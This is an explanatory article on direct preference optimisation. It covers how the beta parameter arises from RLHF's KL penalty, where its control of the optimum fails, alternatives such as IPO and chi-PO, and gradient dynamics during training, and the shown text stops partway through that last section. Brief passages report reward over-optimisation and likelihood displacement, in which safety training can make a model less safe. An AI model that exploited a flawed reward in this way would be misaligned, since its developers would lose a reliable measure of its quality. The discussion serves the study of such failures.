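# Regularisation strength in direct preference optimisation and the fair comparison of alignment training methods

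## What is direct preference optimisation, and where does beta come from?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of using such judgements to make a chatbot more helpful. DPO has one setting of its own, a positive number called beta, that controls how close the trained model should stay to the model it started from.

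DPO caught on after a delay, from May to October 2023. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert attributes the delay to people having to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. He lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. DPO also started a family of direct alignment methods, which train on preference data with a loss on the model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

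### Probabilities, preference pairs and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since a product of several hundred small numbers is awkward to work with, practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token of probability one half contributes −0.69 nats, and a response of 200 such tokens comes to about −139 nats. DPO uses this sum directly, while some later methods first divide it by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation.

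Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect prompts (x) with good responses (y) and adjust the model's weights to lower the loss −log π(y|x) for each example, which makes the good responses more probable. Here π is the model seen as a distribution over responses, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a "policy". Developers then train one copy of the fine-tuned model further. This copy is written π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. They freeze another copy as the reference model, π_ref, and measure the first copy's probabilities against it. Where no fine-tuned model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

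A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (for winner and loser). In older datasets, people picked the winner. One example is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, which the DPO paper used and which has 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. Now a strong model usually does the rating. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and their rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

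To say how far training has moved the model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], over responses y that π_θ generates.

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The average is over the trained model's own responses, so a response that π_θ would almost never produce hardly affects it. Best-of-n sampling gives a sense of the scale. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps only the one that scores highest on some test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of this procedure. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives about 6 nats and the best of 60,000 gives about 10, so 10 nats is a great deal of selection, at least when the selection is this direct.

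### Bradley–Terry and the objective of RLHF

To learn from pairs one needs some account of how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. DPO depends on this property, which also means that the data can never fix the absolute level of reward. The model is a strong simplification. It places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent raters who on the whole favour A over B, B over C and C over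 A.

RLHF then proceeds in two steps. First, developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, by choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Then they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Without a constraint, the second step tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data and the language model can drift towards text that it scores unreliably.

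This is where beta comes from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on a reward with a deduction:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − beta · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

A response loses reward to the extent that the trained model has made it more probable than the starting model did. Ziegler and colleagues credited the idea of a KL constraint to earlier work by Jaques and co-authors, and gave several reasons for it. The deduction keeps the responses varied, and it holds the model in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it had a further job, since the raters judged style alone and only the tie to the starting model kept the text coherent and on topic. Averaged over responses, the deduction becomes the KL divergence, and the objective takes the form that nearly all later work starts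 from:

maximise the average of r(x,y) − beta · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

One can read beta as the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. It controlled divergence imperfectly from the beginning. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted beta during the run to aim for a chosen KL value.

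### The derivation of the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this objective has an exact solution, which makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their argument has four steps.

**Find the best model for a given reward.** For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over responses from π, of r(x,y) − beta·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −beta turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/beta. Now define

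Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/beta),

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so π_opt is a proper distribution. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The optimum is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/beta). This reweighting weakens as beta grows, so a large beta leaves the reference model nearly unchanged.

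**Solve for the reward.** The formula for π_opt is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But one can take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x,y) = beta · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + beta · log Z(x).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the choice probability depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards include the same term, beta·log Z(x), so substituting them into the model cancels that term and removes Z(x), which was infeasible to compute.

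**Train by maximum likelihood.** What is left is an expression for the probability of each recorded choice that involves only a language model and its reference. Putting the trainable model π_θ in the place of π_opt and asking for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( beta · Δ ),

Δ = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

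The margin Δ is the trained model's log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected response, minus the same gap under the reference model. (It is named "logits" in the code that Lambert reprints.) The implicit reward of a response is beta·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so beta·Δ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. In this sense DPO still fits a reward model, with the language model itself as the network.

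In an invented example, the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −120 nats to the preferred response and −110 to the rejected one. After some training, these become −118 and −115. The gap has gone from −10 to −3, so Δ is 7. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred response is σ(0.7), or 67%. The loss is 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start, when Δ was zero. The rejected response is still more probable under the trained model. The DPO loss depends on the change relative to the reference model, so a positive margin does not mean that the model would write the better response.

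Rafailov and colleagues prove that the rewriting loses nothing that matters in practice. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt are equivalent, because they predict the same choices and have the same optimal model. As long as the reference model gives every response some positive probability, each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward.

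The proof concerns exact optima, however, and the loss used in practice contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, entering through the use of the reference model. RLHF samples responses from the current model during training and penalises divergence from the reference model. In DPO, all that remains of that penalty is beta, which multiplies a margin measured on a fixed set of pairs. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) repeats the usual rule of thumb that low values of beta make updates aggressive and high values make them conservative.

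### What the original paper claimed

The DPO paper tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on three tasks. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but its approach to tuning is still relevant here.

The most controlled experiment used GPT-2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier created the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the experimenters could plot reward against KL divergence for every run. They trained DPO with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with four KL targets from 3 to 12. The full sweep had 22 runs, including other baselines. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL value, even against a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. A method's quality–KL frontier is the curve of the best quality it attains at each KL divergence, over all the settings tried.

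On summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature and with GPT-4 as judge. Beta was 0.5 for this task and 0.1 by default elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune it, so DPO might do better still. They had no working PPO model for the dialogue task. The public one they tried did no better than its base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a substitute for PPO, and DPO roughly matched it.

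From this they concluded that DPO performs as well as or better than RLHF "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings that a person fixes before training. The IMDb result supports the claim best because both methods got a sweep of four values, though the model was small and the task easy. The four-point gap on summaries is harder to interpret. An untuned beta handicaps DPO, if anything, but the win rates alone don't show how much more search could have improved PPO.

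### The vocabulary of training and evaluation

Training lowers a loss in small steps. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate sets how far they move. DPO uses a very small learning rate, originally 0.000001 by default, with batches of 64 pairs.

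Most language-model training uses an adaptive method instead of plain SGD, commonly AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update in a compact form:

θ ← θ − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·θ.

Here η is the learning rate, m a running average of recent gradients, v a running average of their squares and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v adjusts each weight's step size to its own recent gradients. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero at a rate λ. Weight decay and beta are both called regularisation, but beta controls how closely the model's behaviour stays to that of the reference model.

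A configuration is one full choice of such settings (beta, learning rate, number of epochs, meaning passes through the data, and so on). The simplest way to find a good one is grid search, which trains a model for every combination of a chosen list of values and keeps the best. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) swept at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each method it compared, which gives at least 24 configurations per method if every combination was tried. A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the computing time they take.

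Varying settings together can find better combinations than tuning one and leaving the other at its default. In an image-classification experiment with SGD, Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best combinations of learning rate and regularisation strength lay along a diagonal of the grid. Starting from one good combination, changing either value alone made the results worse, but changing both could still improve them.

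"Best" can mean the highest win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, now usually another language model, picks a model's response over a competitor's. AlpacaEval 2, a common test of this kind, has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the competitor and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily response length changes the score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses went from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate for responses of equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the score only between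 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also change which method wins. In the DPO paper, DPO won 47% of its summary comparisons against PPO when GPT-4 judged with a simple prompt, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of comparisons.

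Using a gold reward model in place of human raters avoids some of this trouble. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those pairs, and then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell even as the proxy score kept climbing. This later stage, in which further training against a preference signal lowers quality by a better measure, is called over-optimisation.

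Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same set-up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If that carries over to DPO, which they did not test, the right distance from the reference model depends on the amount of preference data, and a beta that suits one dataset may not suit a larger one.

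It remains to explain how beta affects both the theoretical optimum and a real model during a finite training run, and how to compare two alignment methods fairly if every method has a beta or something like it, along with a learning rate and other settings that can change its score.

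## What does beta control in theory, and where does that control fail?

The objective subtracts beta from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model, so a higher beta should keep the optimum closer to that model. The smallest case for checking this has one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of 50% and 75% of annotators prefer A.

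### Two responses and a divided panel

With many annotators, the average DPO loss is

−0.75·log σ(beta·Δ) − 0.25·log σ(−beta·Δ).

The loss is lowest where σ(beta·Δ) equals 0.75, so beta·Δ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Because the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, Δ is the trained model's log-odds for A, and the corresponding odds are 3^(1/beta).

| Beta | Odds for A | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average reward |
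|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 55% | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The last column is the improvement over the reference model, on a scale where A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3.

The implicit reward fits the annotators equally well in every row. Whether beta is 5 or 0.1, it predicts a 75% chance that a rater picks A, and the loss is 0.56. Beta changes how far the model's own behaviour has to move from the reference model to produce that implicit reward. Lowering beta trades fidelity to the reference model for fit to the preferences, but each additional nat of divergence adds less reward. Going from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.16 of reward and 0.24 nats, while going from 0.5 to 0.1 adds only 0.11 of reward and another 0.32 nats. At each optimum, the marginal reward per nat is exactly beta.

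As beta grows without limit, the odds return to 1 to 1 and the trained model approaches the reference model. As beta approaches zero, the model's probability of answering A approaches 1, and the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, its maximum in this example. But if beta is exactly zero, the loss is ln 2 for every model, so it provides no training signal.

At beta = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' proportions, but only because the reference model gives A and B equal probability. In general, the optimal odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/beta, multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model had favoured B by 9 to 1, the trained model would still favour B by 3 to 1 at beta = 1, although three quarters of the annotators prefer A.

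In the row for 0.1, a common default, a response that a quarter of the annotators prefer almost disappears, with odds of 59,049 to 1 against it. Those odds are a margin of 11 nats, which a long response can reach through small changes to each token. Spread evenly over a preferred response of 200 tokens, the margin raises each token's probability by about 6%.

The same pattern appears in real models. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and checked how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly. For the model based on Mistral 7B, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.005 raised the accuracy of the implicit reward modestly, from 71.8% to 76.6%. The accuracy of the model's own probabilities, which was 43.5% before training, rose from 49.5%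 to 70.4%. The model itself therefore favoured the better response in most pairs only when beta was small. The smaller beta also left more tokens with very large changes in probability, and the other model, Tulu 2, degenerated at 0.005.

### The noise hidden in beta

The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes a fixed relation between a gap in reward and how reliably raters notice it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes this relation explicit with a noise scale s_a, which is large when annotators are erratic. A rater then picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/s_a). Writing λ for the KL coefficient of the reinforcement learning objective, the gap in implicit reward is λ·Δ, and the predicted probability of the recorded choice becomes σ((λ/s_a)·Δ). The number in front of the margin is the one that a developer sets, so

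beta = λ/s_a.

The conventional formulation sets s_a to 1, which makes beta and λ look like the same thing.

Preference data cannot separate the size of the reward gap from the noise scale. A reward gap of 1.10 with a noise scale of 1 produces the same 75:25 split as a gap of 2.20 with a noise scale of 2. Doubling all rewards, the noise scale and λ together changes neither the recorded choices nor the optimal model.

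This matters when a developer carries a value of beta from one dataset to another. If a second panel has the same tastes as the first but twice the noise, it splits 63:37 instead of 75:25. At beta = 1, the optimal odds for A then drop from 3:1 to 1.7:1, and beta must be lowered to 0.5 to restore them. But a panel no noisier than the first could also split 63:37 because its preferences are weaker, and for that panel the lower odds would be correct. A developer who has only the choices cannot distinguish these cases, and so cannot tell whether to lower beta.

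### When the annotators all agree

Beta no longer controls the optimum when every annotator prefers A. The loss is then −log σ(beta·Δ), which keeps falling as the margin Δ rises, so no finite margin minimises it. The best model never produces B, whether beta is 0.1 or 1,000.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reached this result by analysing rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response wins with certainty only if its reward is infinitely higher, and an infinite reward outweighs any finite KL penalty. They point out that finite data routinely make preferences look certain. If 80% of people would prefer A and three of them label the pair, all three choose A about half the time. If only one person labels it, which is common, the recorded preference is always unanimous. A response that appears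 once and loses has no recorded wins, so the optimum gives it zero probability based on one judgement.

The argument was tested on a model small enough to train to convergence, with three possible responses and one parameter for each. In the data, the first response is preferred to the other two, and the second is preferred to the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on the first response at every beta tested.

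Their remedy starts from a more general objective:

maximise the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − beta · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the model, y′ from whatever distribution supplies the comparisons, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds of winning. That function has no ceiling. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and the last step to certainty counts for infinitely much. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so that a response's reward is just its chance of winning and cannot exceed 1. The KL penalty then always carries some weight. (Conventions vary here. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the same objective with 1/beta in front of the KL term, so in its formulas a larger beta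 means weaker regularisation.)

For a recorded pair, the IPO loss comes out as

(Δ − 1/(2·beta))².

DPO rewards any increase in the margin, while IPO penalises a margin that overshoots its target of 1/(2·beta). In the two-response example with unanimous annotators, IPO's optimal odds for A are 1.6 to 1 at beta 1 and 148 to 1 at beta 0.1. With the 75:25 panel, three quarters of the labels pull the margin towards 1/(2·beta) and one quarter towards the negative of that. The optimal margin is the average over the labels, 1/(4·beta). At beta 0.1 this gives odds of 12 to 1, compared with 59,049 to 1 under DPO. Papers call both coefficients beta, but they are on different scales.

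IPO corrects the optimum, but that doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four responses and left language models to future work. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 5.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with IPO and 9.7% with DPO. The gap may reflect tuning as well as the loss.

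### Why real margins stay finite

The infinite margin is an optimum that no training run reaches. At beta 0.1, a margin of 50 nats already brings the loss for a pair down to 0.007, which leaves little gradient to increase the margin further. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also grant that early stopping limits the damage. These points count against the prediction that DPO must collapse in practice, but the theoretical problem remains. If a margin is finite because training ended, the learning rate and the number of steps help determine it, and beta alone no longer sets the distance from the reference model.

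Mixed labels are a better defence because they make the optimum finite. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs have much the same effect as the 75:25 panel, even though each pair has only one label. If 5% of the labels on otherwise indistinguishable pairs are reversed, the optimum is at beta·Δ = ln 19, a margin of 29 nats at beta 0.1. Developers can also add disagreement through the loss by using cDPO, a variant included in Kruzhilov's survey of related losses. It gives a small weight ε to the reversed label of every pair, so the loss has a finite minimum even when the labels are unanimous.

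The strength of this defence depends on the dataset. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) objects that DPO and its relatives treat each recorded label as certain, although the human judgements behind popular datasets vary. A network large enough to memorise individual pairs can then separate even those whose labels conflict. Some recent datasets contain little disagreement. In the pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, a large model wrote the preferred responses and a small one wrote the rejected ones. Any stylistic trait that distinguishes the two therefore predicts the label perfectly, which is close to the unanimous case.

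### Responses that the data leave out

Even when the optimal margin is finite, it fixes only the difference between two responses. Suppose the example also has a third response, C, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, but the panel still compares only A and B. With the panel's 75:25 split and beta = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is three times as probable as B. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 37.5%, 12.5% and 50% meets this condition, as does one that gives them 0.75%, 0.25% and 99%. Both have a loss of 0.56, but the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.12 nats for the first and 1.04 nats for the second.

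Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the same gap in their own method, IPO. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum requires comparisons that cover every response the reference model can produce. Without that coverage, infinitely many models minimise the loss. No preference dataset covers every possible text, so where the remaining probability goes depends on how the network generalises, which beta does not directly control.

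Preference training can shift probability towards harmful responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies what it calls likelihood displacement, in which training makes the preferred response itself less probable. The loss can fall even when this happens. For example, if training moves the preferred response from −20 to −23 nats and the rejected one from −21 to −30, the margin grows by 6 and the loss falls, but the preferred response has only a twentieth of its former probability. The paper's theory and experiments trace the effect to pairs whose two responses are similar. Two refusals that differ only in wording would be such a pair, since making one less probable tends to make the other less probable too.

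The paper found that the lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could make it less safe. It derives a score from its analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), which compares a model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair. Removing the pairs with high length-normalised CHES scores prevented the unintended loss of safety. Fixing the problem by choosing the data makes sense if the problem comes from what a pair leaves unconstrained.

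Yang and colleagues observed a similar pattern on held-out pairs over one epoch of DPO. Training suppressed both responses, and the margin grew because it suppressed the rejected ones more. They argue that DPO pushes rejected responses down because a probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves little room to raise the preferred response. That seems only partly right, because a whole response at −120 nats has plenty of room to rise, although many of its tokens may already be close to certain. They propose restricting how the weights can change, arguing that DPO's implicit constraint acts only on the model's outputs.

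### Coverage and χPO

Likelihood displacement concerns where probability moves when the data don't determine it. A related issue is how much to rely on reward estimates for responses that the data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL divergence is the wrong measure of the risk of relying on those estimates.

They measure coverage by averaging the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over a model's own responses. This coverage coefficient is 1 for the reference model, 2 for a model that always answers A in the original two-response example, and 1,000 for a model that always gives a response the reference model produces once in a thousand samples. Since their preference pairs come from the reference model, a high value means that the trained model relies on rewards that hardly any data support. KL divergence averages the logarithm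 of the same ratio, so it is only 10 times higher for the model that always gives the rare response than for the one that always answers A (6.9 versus 0.69 nats), while the coverage coefficient is 500 times higher.

A constructed example shows the consequence. The reference model gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time and a worthless one the other 49%. The learner knows that one rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but not which is which. (These probabilities are for a dataset of 100 pairs, and Huang and colleagues make the rare responses rarer as the dataset grows.) There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. If neither does, the two candidate reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

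If it does, the formula for DPO's optimum at beta 0.1 assigns a probability of 60% to the bad rare response and 40% to the safe one. The safe and worthless responses, the two kinds the data contain, both become less probable than under the reference model. Raising beta to about 0.2 increases the safe response's probability to 83%, but raising it further keeps DPO too close to the reference model, which gives worthless answers 49% of the time. Huang and colleagues extend the construction to show that, in general, no value of beta fixes DPO's failure.

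Their alternative, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of the DPO loss, replacing the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities with the ratio plus its logarithm. For ratios above 1, the linear term soon dominates, so a high reward raises a response's probability only modestly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.1, DPO's optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to e^10, about 22,000, while χPO's limit is on the order of 11. In the example, χPO with its best beta puts about 96% probability on the safe response despite having the wrong reward function.

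χPO's shortfall against any competing model is guaranteed to shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, at a rate that depends on how well the data cover that one competitor. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered model that the network could represent. The proof for χPO assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the network can represent the optimal model, and that implicit rewards stay within fixed limits. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. For raters who don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, there is a proof that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind. Beta still has to balance two errors, since a high value makes the model too conservative and a low one lets it exploit mistakes in the reward. When the coverage is unknown, the theory sets beta in proportion to one over the square root of the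 number of pairs.

They also ran a small test, training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as judge. After one epoch at beta 0.05, a standard setting, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a fixed baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four epochs, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At beta 0.005, χPO won 50.6% and DPO 14.7% after one epoch, and DPO fell to 0.5% after four. These results support the claim that χPO withstands weak regularisation and long training, but they give little reason to expect χPO's best result to exceed DPO's at a sensible beta. Comparing the methods at the same beta also favours χPO in a test of robustness, because χPO then stayed much closer to the reference model.

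### Implicit and explicit control of the KL divergence

PPO applies the KL penalty directly to responses it samples from the model during training. In the three-response example, a model that had moved 99% of its probability to C would produce C in nearly every sample, and its average penalty would be about 1.04·beta. For the model that gave C only 50%, the average would be 0.12·beta. DPO never samples from the model, so its loss is the same for both models.

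Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry fit has a finite optimum, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model, even when the raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the labels are unanimous, no finite optimum exists. They suggest that RLHF may hold up better in this case because a separate reward model underfits in practice. It assigns finite rewards where the exact solution would be infinite, so the KL penalty can keep the trained model close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection.

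An explicit penalty limits how far the model moves, but it cannot correct a wrong reward. In the example with the two rare responses, PPO with the same mistaken reward and the same beta has the same optimum as DPO, which puts 60% of the probability on the bad response. Huang and colleagues criticise KL regularisation in RLHF as much as in DPO.

Some intermediate methods add a term to the loss without sampling from the model during training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and then tested skills that those data don't exercise. Scores on HellaSwag (common-sense completion) and on GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems) dropped markedly after both DPO and IPO, but not when the loss included an explicit term for staying near the reference model. IPO's finite target margin evidently did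 not protect performance on text unlike the training pairs. The theory is less encouraging, since Huang and colleagues show that DPO with an extra supervised fine-tuning term still lacks their coverage guarantee unless the set of models that the network can represent has a convexity property that language models don't have.

Finally, DPO matches the KL-regularised optimum only if the network can represent that optimum. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of models it can fit, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) applies the term to DPO. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can express only some reward functions as its implicit reward. If the true reward is not among them, DPO learns the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by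 how often it occurs in the data. This problem remains even with mixed labels and unlimited data. For instance, doubling the share of coding questions in a dataset can change the implicit reward that DPO learns for everything else, even if beta stays the same.

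## What does beta do during an actual training run?

A training run starts at the reference model and ends after a few thousand steps, usually well short of the optimum. How far the model moves therefore depends on the size of the steps, and beta affects that size as well as the optimum. At a fixed learning rate, lowering beta moves the optimum further from the reference model but can also shrink the steps towards it. A smaller beta can thus leave the trained model closer to the reference model, contrary to the textbook reading.

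### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one pair, the loss is −ln σ(beta·Δ). The derivative of −ln σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and the chain rule adds a factor of beta:

d(loss)/dΔ = −beta · σ(−beta·Δ).

The minus sign means that a gradient descent step raises the margin Δ. The size of the expression, beta·σ(−beta·Δ), is the strength of the push on the margin. The sigmoid factor is the predicted probability that a rater would pick the rejected response, so the push weakens as the model fits the pair better. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so Δ is zero and the push is beta/2. A tenfold higher beta starts with a tenfold stronger push, but that push fades at a much smaller margin.

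| Beta | Push at a margin of 0 | At 20 nats | At 50 nats | At 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.0007 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.0038 | 0.0027 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

A preference pair gets a larger gradient at beta 0.1 than at beta 0.01 until its margin reaches about 31 nats. Above that margin, the gradient is smaller at beta 0.1.

*SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also splits the gradient into a scale (beta) and a saturation (the sigmoid). It proves that changing beta for some pairs differs from reweighting those pairs in the loss. A fixed weight multiplies the gradient by the same number at every margin, whereas beta also changes the margin at which the gradient fades.

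Under plain SGD, only the product of beta and the learning rate matters while the margins are still small, so halving beta has the same effect as halving the learning rate. In real runs, Kruzhilov found that the size of the first logged gradient was proportional to beta, to within about 2%, across a twentyfold range of beta.

### Dead zone, peak and decline

Kruzhilov's preprint of August 2026 turns the gradient into a rough prediction of where training ends. He supposes that progress on a pair becomes negligible once the push falls below a tolerance τ. This single number stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate towards the end of a run and the limited number of steps. Setting the push equal to τ gives

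beta · σ(−beta·Δ) = τ, so e^(beta·Δ) = beta/τ − 1, and

Δ* = (1/beta) · ln(beta/τ − 1).

If beta is 2τ or less, the push starts at or below the tolerance and the model does not move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, Δ* climbs steeply as beta grows, reaches its maximum at beta ≈ 4.59τ, and then declines roughly as ln(beta/τ)/beta. The maximum is where the derivative of Δ* is zero. With v = beta/τ − 1, this happens when ln v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59. The largest margin any beta can produce is 0.278/τ.

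With τ = 0.0006, the formula gives no movement at beta 0.001, a margin of 424 nats at 0.002, about 464 at the peak near 0.0028, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The textbook reading holds only for beta above the peak. Quite different values of beta can also give nearly the same margin, such as 270 nats at 0.0015 and 275 at 0.01.

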